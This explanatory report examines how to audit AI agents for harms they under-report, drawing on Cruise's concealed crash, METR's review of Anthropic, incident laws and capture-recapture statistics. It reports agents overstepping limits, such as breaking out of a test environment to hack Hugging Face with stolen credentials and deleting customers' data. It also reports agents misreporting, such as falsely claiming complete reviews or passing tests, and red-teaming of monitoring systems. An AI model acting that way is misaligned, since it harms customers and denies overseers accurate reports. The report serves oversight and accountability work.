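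The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, required a written report within a day of such a crash and an update after ten days. Cruise described the collision in both but left out the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency, obtained the full video on October 13, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company. California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, and the federal regulator fined it $1.5 million in September 2024. That November, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay another $500,000. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines. It halted its driverless service nationwide, its chief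 executive resigned, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive. But the firm was working for Cruise, and it published its findings ten months before Cruise admitted the offence. Whatever the motive, Cruise's staff had noticed the harm, recorded it well and known it was serious. The failure was in disclosing it, so better cameras would not have helped. The truth came out because officials at different agencies compared what they knew, and the DMV could demand the footage and withdraw the permits.

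### What an auditor does

An auditor of an AI agent needs a list of every task the agent worked on, from a source the agent doesn't write, such as billing records. An audit that started from the agent's admissions would find only the harms it had already admitted. Khan and Gopal avoided the same problem in Iraq by choosing areas first and visiting the site of every airstrike in them. The auditor picks tasks from the list at random, with extra weight on those that involved deletions, payments or other irreversible actions.

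An operator that learns which tasks the auditor has picked could alter the logs of those tasks before handing them over. It should therefore deposit hashes of all its logs with an outside party before the auditor chooses. Where possible, the auditor also gets records from other companies whose services the agent used, such as Railway in the PocketOS case. These records may become more important if AI systems start covering up evidence of misbehaviour, as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, expects. In its *Updates*, METR advises companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems.

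Before reading the agent's account of each task, the auditor decides whether harm occurred, so that a confident report doesn't influence the decision. The auditor also has to define harm in advance. Otherwise the operator can argue in each case that the damage, such as a lost backup, doesn't count.

The auditor should also contact people affected by the agent's work, because a log may contain no sign of the harm. At PocketOS, these would include the car-rental companies, whose staff would know which bookings they had lost. A public complaints channel can bring in cases the auditor did not pick. Those cases can show that a type of harm occurs, but not how often, because people who complain are not a random sample.

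Finally, the auditor compares these findings with the agent's reports and the operator's own count, then publishes the disagreements with both sides' reasons, which a single negotiated total would hide. Suppose the auditor finds 40 harms and the operator accepts 25. If the operator rejected the other 15 because they don't appear in its logs, the logging may be incomplete. If it agrees that the events happened but does not consider them harmful, the dispute is over what counts as harm, and readers can judge that.

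### How much access is enough

The access a company grants limits what an auditor can establish. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to examine a model's internal workings and the developer's documents as well as the model's answers. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

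| What the auditor can use | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Whether the conclusions follow from the published evidence | Anything the company left out |
| The model itself | How the model behaves in the auditor's tests | What its agents did in real work |
| Unpublished reports | Whether the public version is a fair summary | Errors in the underlying data |
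| Internal data and staff interviews | Whether the company's conclusions fit its data | Data the company withheld or never collected |
| Original logs, other companies' records and affected people | Whether a particular harm happened | Harm that left no record and that nobody noticed |

In a preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the published summary, although METR approved the final text.

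Another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication review.

A careful reader can find serious faults in a report even without new data. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

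Auditors can also attack a company's monitoring to see what it misses. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new vulnerabilities. METR published the results in October. These tests matter for accountability because a developer can count only the agent misbehaviour that its monitoring catches.

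### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

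On November 5, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR did not examine whether agents had caused harm, but its work is still a useful test of auditing because Anthropic had already published its own answer about the speedup.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public August risk report with the private version, which METR could read. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a twofold acceleration. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure was above two. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR judged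 that the public report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so it was not false, as Cruise's report was. But readers could not tell from it that the estimate was almost two, or that the company thought the true figure might be higher. METR found this out only because it had both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

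METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though rates of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised it.

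Readers can check only part of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. Without that evidence, readers have to rely largely on benchmark scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, or from a slight speed-up to a near tripling.

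METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than omitting evidence silently, but readers must trust METR's judgement about what the hidden evidence showed. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than it would have liked. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

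METR's access had limits too. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa reports. METR could therefore check Anthropic's conclusions against the data it was given, but it had fewer ways to check whether that data was reliable. A developer that wanted to mislead its auditor probably could have. Nothing suggests that Anthropic tried, and it gave METR more access than the evaluators had expected.

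On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than its observations of current models. It is unclear whether METR's findings prompted the change.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor inside a company depends on employees who are willing to talk. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its agents had broken out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

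On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Korbak had worked on the experiments that trained agents to flag their own misbehaviour. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of the violations.

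Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was part of his work and that nobody had explained what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

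Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while helping an auditor with a real safety problem. Outsiders cannot judge whether they are without knowing what information the three shared and what the rules allowed. Only Korbak's account, as reported, links a dismissal directly to METR, so the case is weak evidence that OpenAI generally punishes employees for cooperating with auditors.

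The dismissals could make auditing harder even if OpenAI was right. The researchers feared that the way the company communicated about them had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Employees who don't know what they may tell an auditor will probably say less. A company could reduce that risk by agreeing with the auditor in writing, before the audit starts, on what staff may share and who decides unclear cases.

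### What companies must report by law

Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents to a government, but they cover few of the harms that agents commonly cause.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
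| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days in most cases, ten for a death, two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |

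SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

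A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a thousand agents each destroyed data worth $1 million in separate incidents, the damage would total $1 billion, but none of the incidents would meet the definition.

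The deletions at PocketOS and Replit and the loss of Baude's lecture notes would fall far below the threshold. Unless the Hugging Face break-in caused an injury or a catastrophe, it would qualify only as deception that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. California's definition excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so the Minab strike would probably not qualify even if a model had proposed the target.

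The California law applies to developers of frontier models, so PocketOS, as an operator, had no duty to report, and neither would a company that builds an agent on someone else's model. The law also excludes models that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, although an agent running on one can cause serious damage.

New York legislators amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach more closely, but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred. A developer that takes longer to decide therefore has more time to report, and one that never determines that an incident occurred doesn't have to report it.

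The European definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An operator that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must also tell the provider. But the agent at PocketOS would probably not count as high-risk. Anthropic would have had to consider the deletion under the rules for powerful models instead, though a temporary loss of data is probably not serious enough.

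Illinois will require audits as well as reporting. Its SB 315, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The main advantage of an annual audit over incident reporting is that it doesn't depend on a company first admitting that something went wrong. But the Illinois requirement applies to large frontier developers, so most businesses that use AI agents won't be audited under it.

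A regulator can set a much lower threshold, as with driverless cars. Cruise had to report its crash within a day because one person had gone to hospital. A comparable rule for software agents might require operators to report any irreversible loss of a customer's data. Such a rule would produce many more reports, mostly of minor incidents, and someone would have to read them.

### Secrecy, money and expertise

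Companies have good reasons to keep some information from auditors or the public. Training methods are valuable to competitors, agent logs can contain customers' messages and medical details, and an auditor could leak either. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions cannot remove the risk. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March 2026 attackers had stolen a METR key that gave access to public AI models, and that in May they had tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

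Companies have less reason to keep data about harm secret than data about research. A rival could learn a good deal from Anthropic's training data, but very little from the number of databases its agents deleted or the share of those deletions that the agents admitted. Companies could publish such figures while keeping their methods and customers' details private. If some evidence must stay secret, a second auditor could examine it and report whether it supports the first auditor's conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) favours a stronger remedy for the redactions at Anthropic, a congressional subpoena for the full report.

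A large company can keep the cost of an audit manageable by having the auditor read only a sample of logs. At ten minutes a log, reading 1,000 logs takes about 167 hours, while reading the logs of every task without an admission in the earlier example would take 16,600 hours. Interviewing affected people takes longer, but the auditor can concentrate on tasks where harm was possible. A small operator that can't afford its own audit could share an auditor with other customers of the same agent, since the agent is likely to fail in similar ways for all of them.

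Auditors' findings may also depend on who pays them. If AI developers can choose and pay their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there, laws that require audits may produce equally unreliable reports.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used free tokens (credit for running the company's models). It also has other funding, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to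 withdraw from an audit.

METR rejected the reasoning behind one Anthropic report and judged that another understated the company's acceleration, which is some evidence against the charge that METR cannot be critical. The objection that it lacks authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, while METR works by agreement. If Anthropic ended the agreement, METR could tell the public but could not demand the records.

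The ties that worry Gyges exist partly because few people understand frontier models, and many of those who do have worked at the same companies or know people who work there. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which may spread the work, but Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned in the EconoTimes report that access is not enough without expert evaluators and repeatable tests. Judging whether a model has hidden aims requires rare skills, but database administrators, accountants and ordinary investigators could do much of the work of checking whether an agent deleted a table or sent a payment to the wrong person. AI specialists could help when the dispute is about why the agent acted.

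## Combining admissions, logs and audit

The agent's report, the action log and the outside audit each miss some harms that the others can find, so it makes sense to use them together, in a set order. The agent reports at the end of each run (one task from start to finish), and software compares its report with the log. People then examine every admission and mismatch, while auditors read a random sample of runs in which the agent reported no harm. Affected people send complaints to investigators through a separate channel that neither the agent nor the logging software can block.

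| Part | What it can catch that the others may miss | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | Doubts and guesses that left no trace in the log | Harm the agent did not notice or chose to leave out |
| Comparison with the log | False or missing statements about recorded actions | Harm that follows from an action the agent reported correctly |
| People examining flagged runs | False alarms, and how serious a harm was | Runs that nobody flagged |
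| Random audit | Harm in runs that looked normal, and how common it is | Very rare harm, and harm that left no trace in the log |
| Complaints | Harm that appeared later or outside the system | Harm whose victims don't know about it or don't complain |

### Comparing the report with the log

Software cannot usefully flag every action that a report leaves out, because reports leave out most actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of thousands of real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of what the agent had done. Most of these omissions are harmless, since few users want a list of every file the agent opened.

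Reviewers should therefore start with the logged actions that are hard to undo and check that the AI's report mentions each one. In those sessions, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as recursive deletions. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for people to check all of them. The pattern would also have to cover requests to outside services, like the one that deleted PocketOS's data.

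Software should also check whether a logged action supports each claim in the report. One agent in the study reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed only text searches of the test files.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking agents to review sets of files, then checking the transcripts to see which files they had looked at. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent had seen no distinctive line from at least one file. It admitted the gap in 152 of those runs (20%), did not mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. Someone relying on admissions alone would have missed 80% of the incomplete reviews that the transcripts revealed. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that looked at every file.

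Software can easily check whether an agent opened a file. Many other claims need judgement, and an AI model may accept them too readily. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check 99 claims against the logs, it found support for 67%, but a human reader found support for only 36%. Operators should check claims with fixed rules where they can and send doubtful cases to people.

Telling the agent to check its own report is a poor substitute for an independent check. In an experiment in *The Agent Knew* (2026), researchers asked agents to compare what they were about to report with what they had done, and the number of false reports went up.

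People who examine a flagged run should read the records before the agent's explanation. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) built a simulated supply chain of six agents, introduced a defect at one step, and asked an AI auditor to find that step. In one set of runs, when no agent had named the right step, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time from the agents' reports and 60.3% of the time from the original documents. Deleting the line in the reports where agents named a suspected step raised the auditor's success rate with those reports from 4.1% to 45.2%.

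The agents' suspicions still helped when at least one agent had named the right step. In those cases, deleting the line lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. Reading the records before the explanation might keep most of both benefits, though Arslan did not test that order. Human investigators may also be harder to mislead than the AI auditors in the experiment.

### How many runs to read

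Suppose an operator's agents complete 100,000 runs, and auditors read a random sample of 2,000. They find 16 harmful runs, four of which the agents had admitted. Since 0.8% of the sample was harmful, the auditors estimate 800 harmful runs in total. The estimated reporting rate is 4 out of 16, or 25%.

A different sample of 2,000 would have given somewhat different numbers. The standard 95% intervals are about 490 to 1,300 for the number of harmful runs and about 10% to 49% for the reporting rate. The reporting rate is so uncertain because it is based on only 16 cases.

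The operator can narrow that range without auditing more runs. People already examine every admission, so the operator knows how many true admissions there were in all 100,000 runs. Suppose there were 200. The auditors can then audit only silent runs. If they find 12 harmful ones in 2,000, they would estimate about 600 unreported harms, with an interval of roughly 340 to 1,040. The estimated reporting rate is still 25%, but its interval is now 16% to 37%.

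If the auditors had found no harm in their original sample, there could still have been some. With 150 harmful runs among the 100,000, a sample of 2,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.0015)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs in the sample. Here that gives 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is 150 runs in 100,000. Lowering the limit to 10 runs would mean reading about 26,000 logs, which would take 4,300 hours at ten minutes each.

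When harm is rare, auditors can learn more by reading extra runs from the groups where they expect to find it. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers aimed to read equal numbers of transcripts that an automatic scanner had flagged and transcripts it had not. They still struggled to find 100 real violations, and their estimates of how many the scanner caught had wide intervals.

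Auditors who sample this way have to weight their results. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 runs involved an irreversible action, and the auditors read 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the other 95,000. They find 50 harmful runs in the riskier group and two in the rest. Each run they read in the riskier group represents five runs, and each of the others represents 95, so they estimate 50 × 5 + 2 × 95 = 440 harmful runs in total. If they ignored the weights and scaled up 52 in 2,000, they would report 2,600.

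*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used weights of this kind to test its automated judges. The person reading each transcript could not see the judge's verdict, which is a sensible precaution for auditors too.

Auditors can also pick runs because they look odd. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests checking successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. These runs are useful for discovering new problems, but auditors should leave them out of the estimate because they are not a random sample.

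### Estimating harm that the logs miss

Reading more logs will not reveal a harm that left no trace in them. Complaints can reveal some of these harms, and the overlap between complaints and admissions gives a rough estimate of how many remain undetected. This method is called capture–recapture, and ecologists use it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If a third is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

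Suppose agents correctly admit 120 harms, affected people complain about 90, and 30 are on both lists. The operator then knows of 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 harms. The agents admitted a third of the harms that people complained about. If they admitted the same share of all harms, the total is:

120 × 90 ÷ 30 = 360

Half of the harms would then be on neither list. Chance alone could move the estimate by about 90 in either direction.

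The formula assumes that being on one list makes a harm no more or less likely to be on the other. That is often false, because both agents and customers notice a crashed website more easily than a lost backup. In the table, the agents and customers produce the same lists as before, but the true total is 1,000.

| | Conspicuous harms | Quiet harms | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
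| Agents admit | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| People complain about | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| On both lists | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Estimate from the formula | 100 | 900 | 360 |

Nearly all the overlap comes from the conspicuous harms, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. Estimating conspicuous and quiet harms separately gives the right answer here, but the estimate for quiet harms depends on only three matches and would be 1,350 with two.

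The same problem affects counts of people killed by American police. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had two lists covering eight years, which together contained 5,324 deaths, and estimated the true number at 7,427. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, pointed out that more than half of the states had relied entirely on the media to find cases for one of the lists. A death that made the news was probably more likely to be on the other list too. Lum and Ball measured how strongly lists of killings overlapped in five other countries and used the results to correct the American estimate to about 10,000, which would mean that nearly half of the deaths were on neither list. The correction assumes that the American lists depended on each other about as much as the foreign ones.

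Lists of deaths in Iraq show how strongly reporting can favor conspicuous cases. Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, compared the US military's leaked incident log with a public list based mainly on press reports. The public list had likely matches for 94.1% of the logged events that killed 20 or more people, but for only 17.4% of those that killed one.

#### Matching the two lists

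The estimate also depends on correctly matching entries that describe the same harm. If investigators in the first example missed ten of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise from 360 to 540. If they wrongly matched ten extra pairs, it would drop to 270. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of nine communities in Yemen, warns of both errors, because many people there share names. Agents' runs have unique identifiers, but a customer who complains about a missing booking is unlikely to know which run deleted it.

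Researchers can disagree widely about how many deaths in one record also appear in another. Iraq Body Count's *Iraq War Logs* (2010) estimated that the military log contained 15,000 civilian deaths missing from the group's own list. Carpenter and colleagues found matches for only 46.3% of the deaths in their sample, which would leave about 35,000 of the log's 66,000 deaths unmatched. The two comparisons may have covered slightly different deaths, but the gap is large enough to change any estimate based on them.

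An operator can also affect the overlap without meaning to. If it notifies customers whenever an agent admits harm, many of them will complain about harms already on the agents' list, and the estimate will be too low. If it repairs admitted harms before customers notice, few of those harms will lead to complaints, and the estimate will be too high. The operator should therefore record whether each complaint came in before the operator contacted the customer or repaired the damage. A third list, such as incidents recorded by the companies whose services the agent used, would let statisticians estimate some of the dependence between the lists instead of assuming there is none.

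#### Counting the dead

Experts have presented capture–recapture estimates in court, including at the trial of the former Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević, as Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019) note in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*. In Peru, a truth commission had records of 21,951 people killed between 1980 and 2000 and estimated a total of 69,280. Victims of the Shining Path guerrillas were often on the commission's list but rarely on those of human rights groups, so the lists had few of these victims in common. Using better methods and a large new list, Manrique-Vallier and colleagues reached a cautious estimate of 58,234 and a less cautious one of 65,958. These totals were up to 16% lower than the commission's, but both studies concluded that most deaths were missing from the commission's original records.

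In Gaza, researchers can compare a capture–recapture estimate with a survey. *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) applied capture–recapture to two lists from the Palestinian health ministry and one from obituaries on social media. It estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024, and concluded that the ministry had under-reported them by 41%. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 2,000 households about what had happened to each member. It estimated 75,200 violent deaths by January 5, 2025, and the ministry's figure for that period was 35% lower.

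The survey did not depend on the ministry's lists, so the similar results are good evidence that capture–recapture can give a reasonable estimate even in a war. The ministry missed at least a third of the estimated deaths even though, unlike the American-led coalition in Iraq and Syria, it was not reporting on its own conduct. An operator may therefore undercount harm by as much without concealing anything.

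### What should follow an admission

Agents and operators will keep reporting harm only if admissions have the right consequences. Developers should not lower an agent's reward for admitting something. When Google did this by accident, the penalty led a model to leave more of its shortcuts unreported.

Developers can follow this rule and still penalise bad behaviour. They can take the cases they penalise from a random audit of training runs and apply the same penalty whether or not the agent admitted the harm, so that an admission doesn't affect the agent's chance of a penalty. They can still use admissions to fix the causes of harm, such as an unclear instruction or an access key with too many permissions.

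Operators can also punish admissions by choosing agents that make fewer of them. Suppose one agent causes 800 harms and admits 200, while another causes 400 and admits 300. An operator that compared only admissions would pick the first agent, which causes twice as many harms. It should instead compare the audits' estimates of total harm.

The operator should remain liable for the harm whether or not the agent admits it. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility by using agents that apologise readily. Claims against others, such as the developer or a hosting company, would still be possible. Regulators can reduce fines for operators that report promptly, but the victim's compensation should stay the same.

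Kaplow and Shavell's rule gives a rough size for the fine for concealing harm. Suppose reporting a harm costs the operator $1,000 in lost business and legal fees, and anyone else could discover it only through an audit of 2% of the runs with no reported harm. An operator that cares only about money will report the harm only if the fine for hiding it is at least $1,000 ÷ 0.02, or $50,000. The fine could be smaller for harms that customers are likely to notice.

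Nobody should close a case just because the agent reported no harm. An investigator who rejects a complaint should name the record they checked and explain why it would have shown the harm if it had occurred. The American officers who used 82 seconds of video to reject the report of deaths in Zerai could not have met this standard. If no suitable record exists, the investigator should mark the case as unresolved rather than harmless.

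#### Improving the model or suing its owner

An admission can help a developer improve its model, but it can also help a customer sue the operator, the company that uses the model. If any frank report may end up in court, operators have a reason to instruct their agents to write less, or to buy agents that admit less. Developers who want to sell to those operators then have a reason to train agents to admit less.

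Keeping all admissions out of court would be worse. The agent's report may be the first account an injured customer can get, and sometimes the only one that identifies the relevant part of the log. A company could also protect itself from claims by having agents do work that its employees used to report on. Pilots can report to NASA in confidence because the FAA can still use other evidence against them, but many of an operator's customers have no evidence besides the agent's report.

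A reasonable compromise separates the facts in an admission from the agent's judgement of itself. Injured people should be able to use the facts, such as which table the agent deleted and when, together with the log entries that confirm them. A statement like "I violated every principle I was given" should count for little in deciding who was at fault, because nobody can verify it. The developer can receive a copy of the admission without the customer's details and use it to improve the model.

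American federal courts make a similar trade-off. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, injured people generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that owners are not afraid to make repairs. Injured people can still prove negligence with other evidence.

The compromise does not stop an operator from telling its agents to keep quiet. But a complete log includes the instructions its agents received, so auditors can look for such orders. An operator that gives such an order should lose any reduction in its fines.

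### When the checks fail together

Several checks are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the operator in the earlier example, whose agents left 600 of 800 harms unreported, hires an AI auditor to read every log. The auditor also misses 75% of harms. It will find 150 of the 600 if its mistakes are unrelated to the agents', but if it runs on the same model as the agents, it will tend to miss the harms the agents missed.

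Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for this. If the agent and the auditor each miss a share p of harms, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the agents and the auditor each miss a harm with probability p = 0.75, and their misses have a correlation of 0.9, both miss about 73% of the harms, or 585 of the 800. The auditor finds only 15 that the agents left out. Extra copies of the auditor would add little, because even at a correlation of 0.5, no number of copies is worth more than two independent auditors.

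Ghanem and Al-Bander also modelled an internal audit that used a human team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs. The modelled audit found 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have seen. They assumed the main inputs, including how strongly the two agents' failures were linked, so the figure illustrates the danger but does not measure it.

Real models share some mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models tended to make more similar errors, although the models it tested are now old. Evidence also suggests that mixing models helps. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models from three companies looked for planted defects in a public test case. Each company's model missed different defects, but together they found them all.

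An operator can test its auditor by planting records of known harms in the logs. If the auditor finds 30 of 40 planted cases, it probably catches about 75% of similar real ones, so finding 12 real cases would suggest there are about 16 in total. The planted cases have to resemble real harms, including ones that are hard to notice, or the auditor will seem better than it is.

Logs that the operator controls are another weakness, even with a hash chain. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses and had to set aside 82 because it might have read only part of each page. Most of the 82 had hit a size limit. A record that was cut short still has a valid hash, so each log entry should include whether the recording finished.

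The audited company should not choose the sample, just as the military did not choose the areas for the 2017 ground survey in Iraq. Suppose the company offers auditors only its 90,000 "routine" runs, which contain 80 of the 800 harmful ones. In a random sample of 2,000, the auditors would expect to find about two harmful runs. Applying that rate to all 100,000 runs, they would estimate roughly 90 harmful runs, about a ninth of the true number, even if everything they read was genuine.

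A company could combine all of these weaknesses by giving its own logs of its routine runs to an auditor built on its agents' model. The result would be little better than a self-report. To make such weaknesses visible, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which components it shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the audit's overall grade. An audit by an auditor appointed by a regulator would get at most 1 if it relied on logs that the agent's provider could rewrite. Averaging the grades would raise that score because the auditor is independent, even though its evidence is weak.

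### Matching the checks to the stakes

An operator cannot investigate every minor error as thoroughly as a death. The table lists a suggested minimum investigation for each of three risk levels, with each row adding to the one above it.

| Worst likely harm | Minimum checks |
|---|---|
| Easy to reverse, such as a bad edit to a draft | Automatic comparison of reports with logs, people to examine admissions and mismatches, a complaints channel, and a small random sample |
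| Costly but repairable, such as a payment to the wrong person | Separate records from the services the agent used, and regular random audits by an outside body |
| Irreversible or dangerous, such as the loss of the only copy of medical records | Human approval before the action, a person to read the log of every such run, and an outside investigation of any suspected harm |

The cost of an audit gives a rough guide for the first two levels. Reading 2,000 logs takes about 333 hours, or $20,000 at $60 an hour. If the operator's 800 harmful runs cost customers $10 each, the damage totals $8,000, and a smaller sample would be more sensible. At $1,000 per run, the damage is $800,000, and the audit recovers its cost if it helps prevent 2.5% of that damage.

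This calculation does not work for rare disasters. A random sample of 2% of runs has a 2% chance of including the one run that did catastrophic damage, so people have to read every run in which such damage was possible. When the harm would happen outside the computer, as with weapons or medical treatment, investigators also need to visit the site or speak to people who were there.

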